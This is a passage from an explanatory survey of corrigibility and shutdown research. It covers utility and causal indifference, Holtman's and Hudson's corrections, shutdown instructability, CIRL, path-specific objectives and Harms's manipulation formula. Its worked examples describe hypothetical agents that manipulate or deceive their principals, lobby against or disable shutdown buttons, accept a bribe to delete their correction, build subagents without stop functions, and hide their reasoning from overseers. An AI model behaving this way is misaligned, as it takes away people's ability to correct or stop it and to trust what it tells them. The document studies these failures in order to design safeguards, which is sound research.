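Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down and receives a bonus that compensates it for not getting heads.

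The agent would give up as much as 5 units of U_N to have the arm, though it would give up nothing just to change the chance of a press. These are consistent because the arm also ties the press to bad luck. The agent counts only cases without a press, so the arm removes bad luck from those cases.

People can serve the same purpose as the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button for it. The agent may also gain by changing how they react to good luck. Suppose the programmers find heads suspicious and press the button half the time they see it, but never when they see tails. Heads then make up only a third of the cases without a press, and the agent scores 3.3 by watching the coin. Persuading the programmers to stop pressing on heads would raise the score to 5. Soares and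 colleagues warn that such an agent would have an incentive to modify the programmers.

The design also fails to ensure that subagents obey shutdown commands. For example, the agent might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, where software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly more work. Obedient software might be worth 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S if the programmers press the button, while disobedient software is worth 100.01 under U_N and −1,000 under U_S. For the disobedient software, f is 100.01 + 1,000 = 1,100.01. Adding f to −1,000 gives the agent 100.01 even if the programmers press the button, so it omits the stop function to gain 0.01.

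The penalty half of f is responsible, because it subtracts the expected value of U_S, so a worse shutdown gives the agent more compensation. Arbital's *Utility indifference* concludes that designers should never put a minus sign in front of a utility function, and adds that a self-modifying agent would drop its own shutdown function for the same reason. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. They consider the subagent problem harder, since compensating the agent for a loss of value under shutdown is central to the method. They say a version by Armstrong avoids it, but that version still makes agents act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) presents an "indifferent" agent of this general kind, which has no motive to manipulate the process that selects its values.

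### Events that the agent cannot rig

One family of repairs makes the agent's reward depend on something it can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain the idea with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests it takes for adults. Later, it works at the bar and gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. A human checks 1% of guests, corrects any mistake and gives the robot a penalty of 1 for it. The robot gives everybody a wristband because it can then expect 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough.

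Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour makes no difference to its expected probability. Wearing a wristband is riggable, so they replace it with whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards, which depends only on the guest's age. They prove that a robot with this reward gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. An agent designed this way would follow the decision its principal would have made if the agent had kept to some default policy. It gains nothing by influencing the real decision, but it doesn't obey it either, so the method is no use to people who want actual control, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out.

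Their second method uses rare events that really happen. The robot is now scored only on guests whom the human happens to check, with 1 for serving an adult and −1 for serving a minor. The robot can't influence whom the human checks, and it can never be sure that a guest won't be checked. It therefore treats every guest as one who might count, and again serves only those it believes are adults.

*Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, attribute to Taylor (2016), applies similar reasoning to a shutdown button. The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* builds it from a three-sided die that the agent can't see. With a tiny probability, the die triggers a hidden mechanism that jams the button. With the same tiny probability, it triggers one that presses the button automatically. Otherwise, the button works as usual. The agent earns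 U_N only if the button has jammed and U_S only if the mechanism has pressed it, so with equal weights it maximises

½ E[U_N | do(no press)] + ½ E[U_S | do(press)].

Here "do" means that something other than the agent or the principal sets the button. The agent gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because force has no effect on it in the worlds that count toward the agent's score. The arm in the coin example becomes useless, because the agent learns nothing about the coin from a jammed button. The subagent problem also goes away. The disobedient software scores about −450 and the obedient software 50, so the agent includes the stop function.

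The equal weights would not be enough without the "do". Arbital describes a mixture that fixes the weights at 0.75 for U_N and 0.25 for U_S but uses ordinary conditional probabilities. An agent using this mixture would buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Causal indifference has two problems of its own. First, the agent ignores almost all of the real probability and acts as if a button press were unrelated to whether people want one, so it will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. Second, and more important here, the design removes the agent's incentive to influence whether people try to press the button, but not its incentive to influence what they do if the button fails. If people try to press a jammed button and nothing happens, they will look for another way to stop the agent,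 such as bombs. The agent earns U_N in these worlds, among others, so it has reason to manipulate people into not resisting.

Carey and Everitt compare the conditions under which each kind of indifference produces an agent that shuts down when it should. Utility indifference requires that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, which isn't true if it has built machinery it can't stop. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists. For both, they must assume that an indifferent agent leaves its principal ready to request shutdown whenever it is needed.

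### Compensation at the moment of the press

Another family of repairs keeps the compensation but changes when or how the agent calculates it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that switches from a reward R to a reward R′ at a known time. At the switch, it receives what it could have expected from R, minus what it now expects from R′. Assuming the agent knows the true model of its world, they prove that it pursues R as well as it can before the switch and R′ as well as it can afterwards. They note that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the compensation, and suggest shrinking one of its terms slightly to make it more stable.

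Whether an agent is indifferent depends on how its reward is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it could expect once it had reached the state where people can shut it down. This does not make the agent indifferent to entering that state in the first place, so it may still prefer to avoid it.

*Double Corrigibility* points out that compensation also gives the agent a reason to tamper with its own beliefs. An agent that expects its goal to be switched gains by first altering its estimates, so that it expects high value under the old goal and low value under the new one. The post proposes a second layer of compensation that cancels any gain from changing the estimates.

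Holtman's correction takes effect at the time step when people press the button. It adds the value the agent could expect from the current state under its normal goal, and subtracts the value it expects under its shutdown goal. Because the calculation starts from the current state, a coin that has already landed tails still counts as tails, and the agent gains nothing by arranging a press after bad luck. Holtman tested the corrected agent in the car factory with lobbying powers between 0.2 and 5 time steps of delay per attempt. It never lobbied, while the uncorrected agent lobbied at every setting.

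Holtman's answer to the subagent problem is less complete. With the correction alone, the factory agent didn't care whether a second assembly line could stop on command. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 to the normal goal for any state from which the agent could not score at least 5 on the shutdown goal, and the agent then built a line that could stop. However, the shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to put a stop function on a line that made only petrol engines. Holtman expects that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, so the claim that the design meets all five requirements rests partly on that assumption.

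The proof also assumes a world in which the agent can and will preserve its reward function. In one simulation, a "Bribal Cat" offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six and then went back to lobbying. The correction also doesn't cancel other reasons to interfere with the button. The agent pressed or disabled it when doing so happened to raise that step's production by 1%.

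Holtman's agent also plans as if no press will come. In one run, it interrupted production to improve the petrol line one step before a press that it could predict exactly, and never used the improvement.

### A right to refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead has the agent choose, with every action, whether to accept or reject changes to its goal. The agent loses no reward by rejecting them, so it has no reason to give up reward to avoid a change in some other way. The designers score each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent rejected all changes, whether or not it actually does, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximizes only its score for the current step, so it doesn't protect its goal for the sake of future scores.

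Hudson's example is an agent that can unplug its off-switch before doing a task. Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging the switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and the human will try to stop the agent.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject changes | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept changes | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept changes | 9 | 9.1 |

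Under the original goal, the agent does best by ignoring the human, but the transformed goal makes it best to leave the switch alone and let the human stop it. The arm in the coin example gains nothing, because an agent that rejects a change after tails still has tails.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent's best actions are the same as they would be if legitimate requests could never change its goal. This holds for any original goal that doesn't value avoiding changes for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as the original until somebody requests a change, provided the world doesn't react differently to the two goals. The agent gains nothing by altering its own beliefs, since the designers can give it the reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

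Hudson can extend the method to subagents by letting the agent reject changes to them as well, and by penalising it for building any that lack this arrangement. The designers then need to know which actions create such subagents. The basic version also has a gap, because the transformed goal discourages the agent from blocking a request only if blocking takes effort or resources. Hudson proposes making the official channel hard to disrupt, which is easier for a switch than for a conversation, where a misleading sentence takes no more effort than an honest one.

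Hudson tested the method on learning agents in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, but it could disable them. Some of the tiles carried legitimate commands, and the agent was supposed to disable only those that did not. The transformed agent usually did this. Four other agents almost never did: a standard agent, two with an extra reward for accepting changes, and one with acceptance hard-coded.

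In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change to its goal. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour. An agent with a large reward for accepting changes also did well, but it often ignored ripe fruit right next to it and went after the supervised fruit to bring about its own correction, as Soares and colleagues' theorem predicts when the reward for shutdown is too high.

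## Does indifference protect what the principal believes?

An indifferent agent gains nothing by changing its principal's decision, but it may still mislead the principal while pursuing something else. Suppose the project report from the first section also goes to customers, and the slanted version attracts business worth 0.5 to the agent, whether or not the project continues. Under utility indifference, the agent scores each option by the payoff it would expect if the principal let the project continue. Silence and the honest warning score 10, and the slanted report scores 10.5. The agent therefore sends the slanted report, which also raises the principal's credence in the project's safety to 0.8.

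Unlike indifference, a penalty on belief shift counts by-products, so the two methods might work better together. The last column of the table is for an indifferent agent with a light penalty subtracted from its score.

| Report | Credence | No safeguard | Penalty only, λ = 15 | Indifference only | Indifference and penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest warning | 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.8 |
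| Slanted report | 0.8 | 8.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |

Alone, the penalty has to outweigh the agent's whole interest in keeping the project going, which takes a λ above about 11.7. Once the agent is indifferent to whether the project continues, the penalty only has to outweigh the 0.5 from the customers, so a λ above about 1.7 is enough. The smaller penalty also discourages the warning less, leaving it worth 0.2 less to the agent than silence instead of 2.5 less. But this advantage depends on the by-product being worth little to the agent.

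Neither version gives the agent a reason to warn its principal. Under indifference alone, the agent does equally well by warning or staying silent, so even the slight effort of writing the warning would make silence the better choice.

### Incentives and side effects in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows which things an agent has reason to control and which it merely affects. It is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some of its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its utility, and the rest for everything else that matters. In the project example, one chain of arrows is

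report → principal's credence → principal's decision → agent's utility,

and another runs from the report through the customers to the agent's utility.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a simple test for such diagrams. An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. Here, such paths run through both the credence and the customers, so an incentive to control either is possible, but whether it exists also depends on the numbers.

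Carey and Everitt use these diagrams to describe how utility indifference and causal indifference both make the agent plan as if its first decision had no influence on the principal's request. In the project example, the agent's calculation then leaves out the chain through the principal's decision, so the agent has no incentive to control the credence. The report still actually changes the credence, but the agent chooses the report for its effect on the customers, and what happens to the principal's beliefs is left to chance.

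### Vigilance and shutdown instructability

Since indifference leaves the principal's beliefs to chance, Carey and Everitt set out what else is needed for the principal to stay in control. Their model keeps the order of events in the shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent makes a decision, a human makes a request, and the agent makes a second decision. It adds the human's own utility, and it counts the agent as shut down only if all of its subagents have stopped too. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't leave, or open a new chat window after the person leaves.

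They define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down with probability 1 if something sets the human's request to "shut down".
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, they can expect less utility from letting the agent proceed than from shutting it down.
- *Caution*: the human's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

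Without the third condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, and even a vigilant human would have no reason to request a shutdown.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility from such an agent is never negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

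Vigilance is a condition on the human's requests, so a person who knows nothing about the agent can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. Better information about the agent's plans lets the person be vigilant with fewer requests. Lying to prevent a necessary request violates the condition, but other kinds of manipulation may not. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If people are better off on balance, a vigilant human need not stop it. The agent may even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

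An agent can also produce good outcomes without a well-informed principal. In one version of the chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the person, works out what they really want, and does the opposite of what they then ask. It shuts down whenever it should. But if the person came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would give them a utility of −1, while shutdown would give them 0. Carey and Everitt take this as a reason to prefer agents that keep people able to give the right instruction over agents that simply act on what people want.

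### Obeying a misinformed principal

Their appendix describes a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. The human wants the agent to shut down half the time. If the agent doesn't manipulate the human, the request always matches what the human wants. A manipulated human may fail to request shutdown when it is needed. The agent's normal objective rewards it for continuing and gives it an extra reward γ for manipulating the human.

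The utility-indifferent agent chooses its first action based on the utility it expects if no shutdown request comes, so it manipulates the human to gain γ and then obeys whatever the human asks. The causally indifferent agent does the same, because this policy earns the highest possible score in both cases it considers. When the human needs a shutdown but doesn't request one, the human's utility is −4. The human's average utility over all cases is −1/4, so the human would have done better to shut the agent down.

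The agent follows every instruction it receives, and γ can be arbitrarily small. A trivial reason to do something else is enough to cause harm here, whereas Soares and colleagues worried about an agent with a strong reason to keep its principal in error. The harm can outweigh the benefits even if missed requests are fairly rare. For example, say the agent's work is worth 1 in the half of cases where the human wants it, shutdown is worth 0, and each missed request is worth −4. Missed requests in one case in eight would then cancel the whole benefit.

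Carey and Everitt propose making the three conditions hard constraints and letting the agent maximise its reward within them. Any agent that satisfies the constraints is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. If designers could write that down, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt hope for approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits or tools that detect lies. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

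### Agents that are unsure of the goal

A different approach, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), makes good instructions useful to the agent. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing what that utility is, so it treats the human's behaviour as evidence about it. A request to shut down is then evidence that continuing is probably a bad idea. The agent has an incentive to follow the human's instructions if they are optimal and it interprets them correctly.

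*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming mistake can remove that incentive. In its example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the agent's formula for the human's reward contains a sign error, so the agent calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so nothing the human could tell the agent about the risky action would change its choice.

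The agent therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the request. If the agent is hard-coded to obey shutdown requests, the human can ask for the safe action and then request shutdown if the agent does something else, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. But the loss returns if the agent can take a route on which the shutdown command isn't available.

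Even without a mistake in its reward formula, a CIRL agent may have reason to manipulate its principal. In an example from Carey and Everitt, the human wants one of three things, and the agent tries to provide the right one. Leaving the human alone and doing as they ask has an expected utility of 2/3. The agent can also manipulate the human in a way it expects to shift every answer one place along, then correct for the shift. If it is right about the distortion, the human gets more than 2/3, so an agent confident that it can decode the answers will manipulate. But if manipulation distorts the answers in some other way, the human gets −2/3.

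### From tampering with rewards to tampering with beliefs

Similar gaps appear in designs that prevent *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Many of these designs assume that what people want is fixed and that only the machine's record of it can go wrong. But when people's beliefs affect the feedback they give, an agent that can change those beliefs has a second way to influence its reward, called *belief tampering*.

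For example, suppose an agent schedules hospital beds to shorten waiting times and judges every plan by its current reward function. It gains nothing by rewriting the function to make it easier to satisfy. But it may foresee that the managers will revise the function if they learn that it is sending patients home too early. It would then keep patients in longer, and waiting times would rise. Locking the reward function against tampering doesn't stop the agent from presenting the readmission figures in a way that hides the problem from the managers.

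The designers could have the agent ignore the possibility that its goal will change. This removes the incentive to mislead the managers but leaves the agent badly prepared for any change, much like the utility-indifferent agents that plan as if no shutdown request will come. The designers could instead drop the stored reward function and have the agent learn directly from the managers. If the managers' wishes are fixed, the agent can only find out what they are, but if those wishes can change, it may gain by persuading the managers that only short waits matter and then providing short waits.

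Helping the managers check the agent's work doesn't remove the incentive either. In *scalable oversight*, people evaluate an agent with advice from other AI systems. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* finds that the agent still has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the human. The same is true when the advice draws on the agent's internal workings, and the agent may then also have an incentive to disguise its reasoning from whoever interprets it. Better advice could still make deception harder.

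A developer could use the managers' feedback only to train a new agent, so that the agent that influenced them gains nothing from changing their views. This requires slower, coarser feedback, and the new agent still learns from people whose views the old one may have changed.

### Leaving the principal's mind out of the calculation

*Path-specific objectives* break the link in the agent's calculation instead. Farquhar and colleagues start with the parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since few people would want a company to write down which ones its software should promote. Farquhar and colleagues don't reward or penalise changes to the delicate part. They score each action as though it had left that part as it would have been under some default action:

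score(a) = utility of a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default.

Causal indifference is a special case, as Carey and Everitt point out, in which the agent ignores its influence on the shutdown request.

In the original project example, with silence as the default and the principal's credence as the delicate part, the agent scores every report as though the credence stayed at 0.5, so all three reports score 5. The agent therefore loses nothing by sending the honest warning, whereas under a belief-shift penalty with λ = 15 the warning scores 2.5 points less than silence. But if the slanted report also attracts customers, it scores 5.5, so the agent sends it, just as the indifferent agent did.

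Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it scores the short way as though the person were still there, which makes that route worthless.

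If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is in the ice cream example. With beliefs, the same flexibility means that the agent may exploit any mistake its principal has already made, including one the agent caused by accident. If the principal wrongly comes to think that a dangerous project is safe, the agent doesn't count correcting the mistake as a benefit.

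The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a part that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling or use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. A principal's beliefs about a project seem less likely to be stable when most of their information comes from the agent running it.

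Their own experiment shows what happens without stability. They simulated a service that recommended articles to ten types of user and earned a reward of 1 for each click. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics the service shows them. With ordinary training, the service encouraged predictable users to stay and their tastes to become even more predictable. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the service chose articles at random. A more accurate service shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift.

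Designers who use this method don't have to decide which beliefs are good, but they still need a way to estimate what the principal would have believed under the default. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

### Can an indifferent agent teach?

An agent's indifference to its principal's beliefs permits careless side effects. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that it would also make the agent useless for one of the most important jobs. Byrnes grants that an AI which supplies information, and doesn't mind what people end up wanting, fits our intuitions about honest advice quite well, but wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them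 to people. Explaining something new and unintuitive means noticing where the listener is confused and trying other approaches until they understand. A teacher who does this is optimising the listener's beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, the teaching may also change what the listener wants.

A causal influence diagram makes the objection more precise. Suppose a teaching agent earns a reward when its student passes a test. In the diagram, the path runs from the lesson through the student's understanding to the reward. If the designers treat all of the student's beliefs as delicate, the agent scores every lesson as though the student had learned nothing from it, so a careful lesson scores the same as a careless one. A belief-shift penalty also discourages teaching, because a lesson that teaches more incurs a larger penalty.

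The objection is weaker against utility indifference, because utility indifference only cancels what the agent would gain or lose from the principal's decision to stop it. The agent can still be rewarded for a student's understanding. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of a person's mind the agent is designed to ignore, and a few of the replies to Byrnes propose ignoring less.

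One commenter suggests that an AI could aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If people understood a powerful argument and still dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not try to change their minds. In the diagram, this means treating only the conclusion as delicate. This separation seems workable for disputed questions with serious arguments on several sides, but it seems harder to apply to a mathematical proof, since anyone who fully understands the proof will normally accept the theorem. The AI could also skew the conclusion by accident. If it is rewarded for getting people to understand arguments, it may teach the ones that are easiest to explain, and these may all favour the same side.

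Another reply would let an AI influence beliefs only in limited and often short-sighted ways. The AI could help people with a question they had asked, without considering what they might do with the answer. It could sometimes raise a concern unasked, if it did so openly and with arguments people could follow. The commenter accepts that this would make the AI's help somewhat worse, but the loss may be modest. A teacher, for example, needs to care whether the student understands today's lesson but doesn't usually need to plan for the student's later decisions. In the project example, the agent would try to make sure the principal understood the danger but would be indifferent to whether the project ended.

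Neither restriction helps if the teacher is wrong. A third commenter points out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants people to understand, and may feel just like the well-informed teacher Byrnes has in mind. Giving an agent a stake in people's understanding makes it more persistent in teaching both its discoveries and its errors. Without that stake, it teaches badly but also does less to spread its mistakes. How much teaching to allow therefore depends partly on how well people can check what the agent tells them.

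Max Harms would instead distinguish between people's plans and their basic values. On this view, an AI could tell somebody that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes had criticised Harms's own proposal for discouraging good advice along with manipulation. Byrnes conceded that this criticism might have been overstated, but had no good idea of how to build such an abstract distinction into the brain-like systems Byrnes studies. The distinction would allow a lot of teaching, but not all teaching of facts, since Harms also worries about an AI that warps people's values by telling them a series of true facts.

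## With what should the principal's mind be compared?

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already tried to turn the worry about warped values into a formula in 2024, as part of a proposal to build agents with corrigibility as their only goal. The formula was a sketch of a score for corrigibility. An agent scores well for giving its principal power and badly for changing the principal's values. Harms defined a change by comparing the principal's values with what they would have been under the *null policy*, in which the agent does nothing. This is the fullest attempt so far to write down a penalty for manipulation. Harms said from the start that the formula was surely wrong somewhere, and withdrew it in 2025 after finding that it rewards an agent for ruining the world.

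### Queen Alice's meals

On Harms's definition, people have power over something to the extent that acting on their values gets them what they value. In Harms's example, Queen Alice rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. She therefore gets pizza at 64.5% of meals, and her average meal is worth 44.5 to her.

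If Alice ordered according to randomly chosen tastes instead, each food would arrive equally often, and her average meal would be worth about 13.3 by her real tastes. The difference, about 31, is her *local power*. With perfect servants, her average meal is worth 70 and her local power is about 57.

In general, let v be a person's values and v′ a set of values drawn at random. Then

local power = average v(outcome) when she acts on v − average v(outcome) when she acts on v′.

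In both averages, Harms assumes that Alice's body language, and everything else about her except her actions, reflects v′. If the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her face, she really gets pizza every time, but the two averages are equal, so her local power is 0. Harms intended this result, because an agent that gives people what they want regardless of what they do leaves them with no control. For the same reason, an agent gains nothing by making Alice order pizza whatever her tastes are.

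Harms gets from local power to *power* by averaging over all the values a person might have, using fixed probabilities that favour simple values. If the probabilities followed the person's actual values, the agent could raise its score by making those values more random. For Alice, Harms treats every whole-number value from −100 to 100 as equally likely for each food. Her power is about 23.5 with the clumsy servants and 42.7 with the perfect ones. *Empowerment* is the principal's expected power under the agent's policy minus that under the null policy, so an agent that trains the clumsy servants to perfection has an empowerment of about 19.

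### Putting a price on changed values

Empowerment alone wouldn't protect Alice's mind, because an agent that could increase her power by remaking her values would do so. Harms therefore adds a measure called sim. It compares how probable the principal's various possible values are under the agent's policy with how probable they are under the null policy, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. One candidate is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harms then defines

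manipulation = (1 + max(0, −empowerment)) / sim − 1

corrigibility = empowerment × sim.

Manipulation is 0 when the agent neither takes power from the principal nor changes the principal's values. The agent's aim is to maximise corrigibility.

The table applies both formulas to Alice, with the clumsy servants as the null policy and invented values for sim. In the third row, the agent teaches her about food, so she always orders her favourite, but some of her tastes change. In the fourth, the agent falsely tells her that any other order would insult the cook, so she orders her favourite every time.

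| Policy | Empowerment | sim | Manipulation | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train the servants | 19 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Train the servants and teach Alice | 27 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Train the servants and lie to Alice | 27 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Obstruct the servants | −10 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Obstruct the servants and change Alice's tastes | −10 | 0.5 | 21 | −5 |

The lie scores best, and its manipulation score is 0. Since sim compares values and not beliefs, a lie that doesn't change Alice's values counts against the agent only if it reduces her power. Many lies do, and Harms compares a false belief to an obstacle in someone's path. For example, if Alice believed that the pizza was poisoned and treated the better of the other two foods as her favourite, her local power with perfect servants would fall from about 57 to 25.5. But a lie that makes her choices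 follow her values more closely counts as help.

The last two rows show a different fault. When empowerment is negative, a lower sim brings the product closer to zero. An agent that is already harming Alice therefore improves its corrigibility score by also changing her tastes, even though its manipulation score doubles. An agent with the option of doing nothing would avoid both policies, because doing nothing scores 0. The fault matters more in training, where a model may try many harmful policies before it finds a good one, and the score would favour the more manipulative of two harmful policies.

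Harms multiplied the two terms because there was no obvious way to convert a change of values into units of power. Multiplying has one clear advantage over a penalty with a weight λ, which stops working once the stakes are high enough. If every option's empowerment became ten times larger, the options' ranking by corrigibility would stay the same. But the agent would still accept a sim of 0.5 for any plan that more than doubled the principal's power.

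### What would have happened anyway

Harms proposed the comparison with the null policy but called it a bad choice, because it discourages an agent from helping people change in ways they would welcome, even by talking about the history of philosophy. In the table, the agent does better by training the servants and teaching Alice nothing. Harms also noted that an agent that had already taught its principal something might gain by making the principal unlearn it. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *offsetting* for the more general behaviour of an agent reversing its own useful effects on the world.

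Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised a further objection in reply to Harms. Suppose a propagandist would convert the principal with probability 0.9 if the agent did nothing, and the agent can reduce the probability to 0.1. If sim is e^(−D), protecting the principal gives a sim of 0.17, so the agent loses 83% of the score it would otherwise get. Dai thought the agent would be penalized this way even if the principal had asked for protection. Harms agreed and added that the agent couldn't even give the principal general tools for self-defence, such as a fortress. In an extreme case, the agent might manipulate the principal itself on behalf of the people it had kept out.

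Dai also asked what would happen if the agent really adopted the null policy. The principal would presumably switch off an agent that did nothing and build another one. If that replacement would have changed the principal's values over the years, those changed values are the baseline, and the real agent has a reason to bring about the same changes, even though the replacement was never built. Harms had also raised this problem.

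### Comparing one moment at a time

Harms prefers to fix this by imagining the agent doing nothing only for the present moment. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing in each minute. It can then compare the principal's values with what they would be if it had just frozen for that minute. A minute's inaction hardly changes anyone's values and gives nobody time to build a replacement. The agent could therefore build the fortress on request, even though the principal's values would end up far from what they would have been if the agent had always been idle.

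Concentrating on the present has advantages beyond the choice of baseline. When Harms averaged the corrigibility score over many time steps with equal weight, an agent once ordered to make paperclips would keep giving weight to that order however often the principal took it back. It might also be reluctant to shut down on command, because later versions of the principal might want a working agent. Concentrating on the present removes these problems, but the agent then has to estimate what time it is, and Harms left open how sharply it should discount other time steps.

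Comparing the principal's mind with its state a minute earlier gives weak protection against slow manipulation. Suppose an agent raises the probability that the principal holds some value from 0.5 to 0.8. In one step, the divergence D is 0.19. In ten equal steps, each compared with the step before, the divergences add up to only 0.02, because D grows roughly with the square of a small change. An agent penalized for D would therefore manipulate in the smallest steps it could. A distance that grows in proportion to the change, like the one in the project report example, doesn't have this weakness if the designers add up all the steps.

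Even then, a principal who has changed becomes the new standard of comparison, so the agent will protect the principal's current values, including any that somebody instilled earlier by manipulation.

### Why Harms withdrew the formula

Harms discarded the formula because of a fault in the definition of power, which subtracts an average of the principal's own values. Suppose the agent can see both what the principal really values and what the principal's action expresses. In the average that raises the agent's score, the action expresses v while everything else about the principal reflects v′, so the two usually conflict. In the average that is subtracted, both reflect v′, so they agree. The agent can therefore raise its score by obeying when the two conflict and doing something terrible when they agree.

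Harms had predicted that such an agent would be obedient in both cases. The paper argued that an agent that could see only v′ couldn't do much harm by the standard of v, and that an agent that ignored what the action expressed would do worse in the other average. This argument left out outcomes that are terrible by almost any values, which an agent can bring about without knowing v.

Suppose Alice always orders her favourite food, and the kitchen also has a rancid stew that she would rate at −100 whatever her other tastes. Servants who bring what she orders give her a power of about 50. If they instead compare her order with her face and serve stew whenever the two agree, the first average falls from about 50 to 0, because a third of the random pairings agree by coincidence. The subtracted average falls from 0 to −100, so Alice's power rises to about 100. But the real Alice would get stew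 at every meal, because her order always matches her face.

Harms concluded that, on a larger scale, the formula would lead an agent to make itself uncorrectable and turn as much of the universe as possible into things that most minds would hate. The sim factor does not prevent this, because the agent can ruin the world without changing what anyone wants.

Harms considered two repairs. The first drops the subtracted average, so the agent no longer gains by causing harm. But when the principal's instructions are unclear, the agent then has reason to do whatever most possible values would favour, which may mean gathering power until the principal clarifies the instructions. The second replaces the subtracted average with one in which the action and the principal's other signs come from two different random sets of values. This stops the agent from recognising the subtracted case, but it makes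 the formula more complicated and keeps the minus sign. Harms discarded the formula except as a warning, adding that people should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of human values. Arbital had drawn nearly the same lesson from utility indifference.

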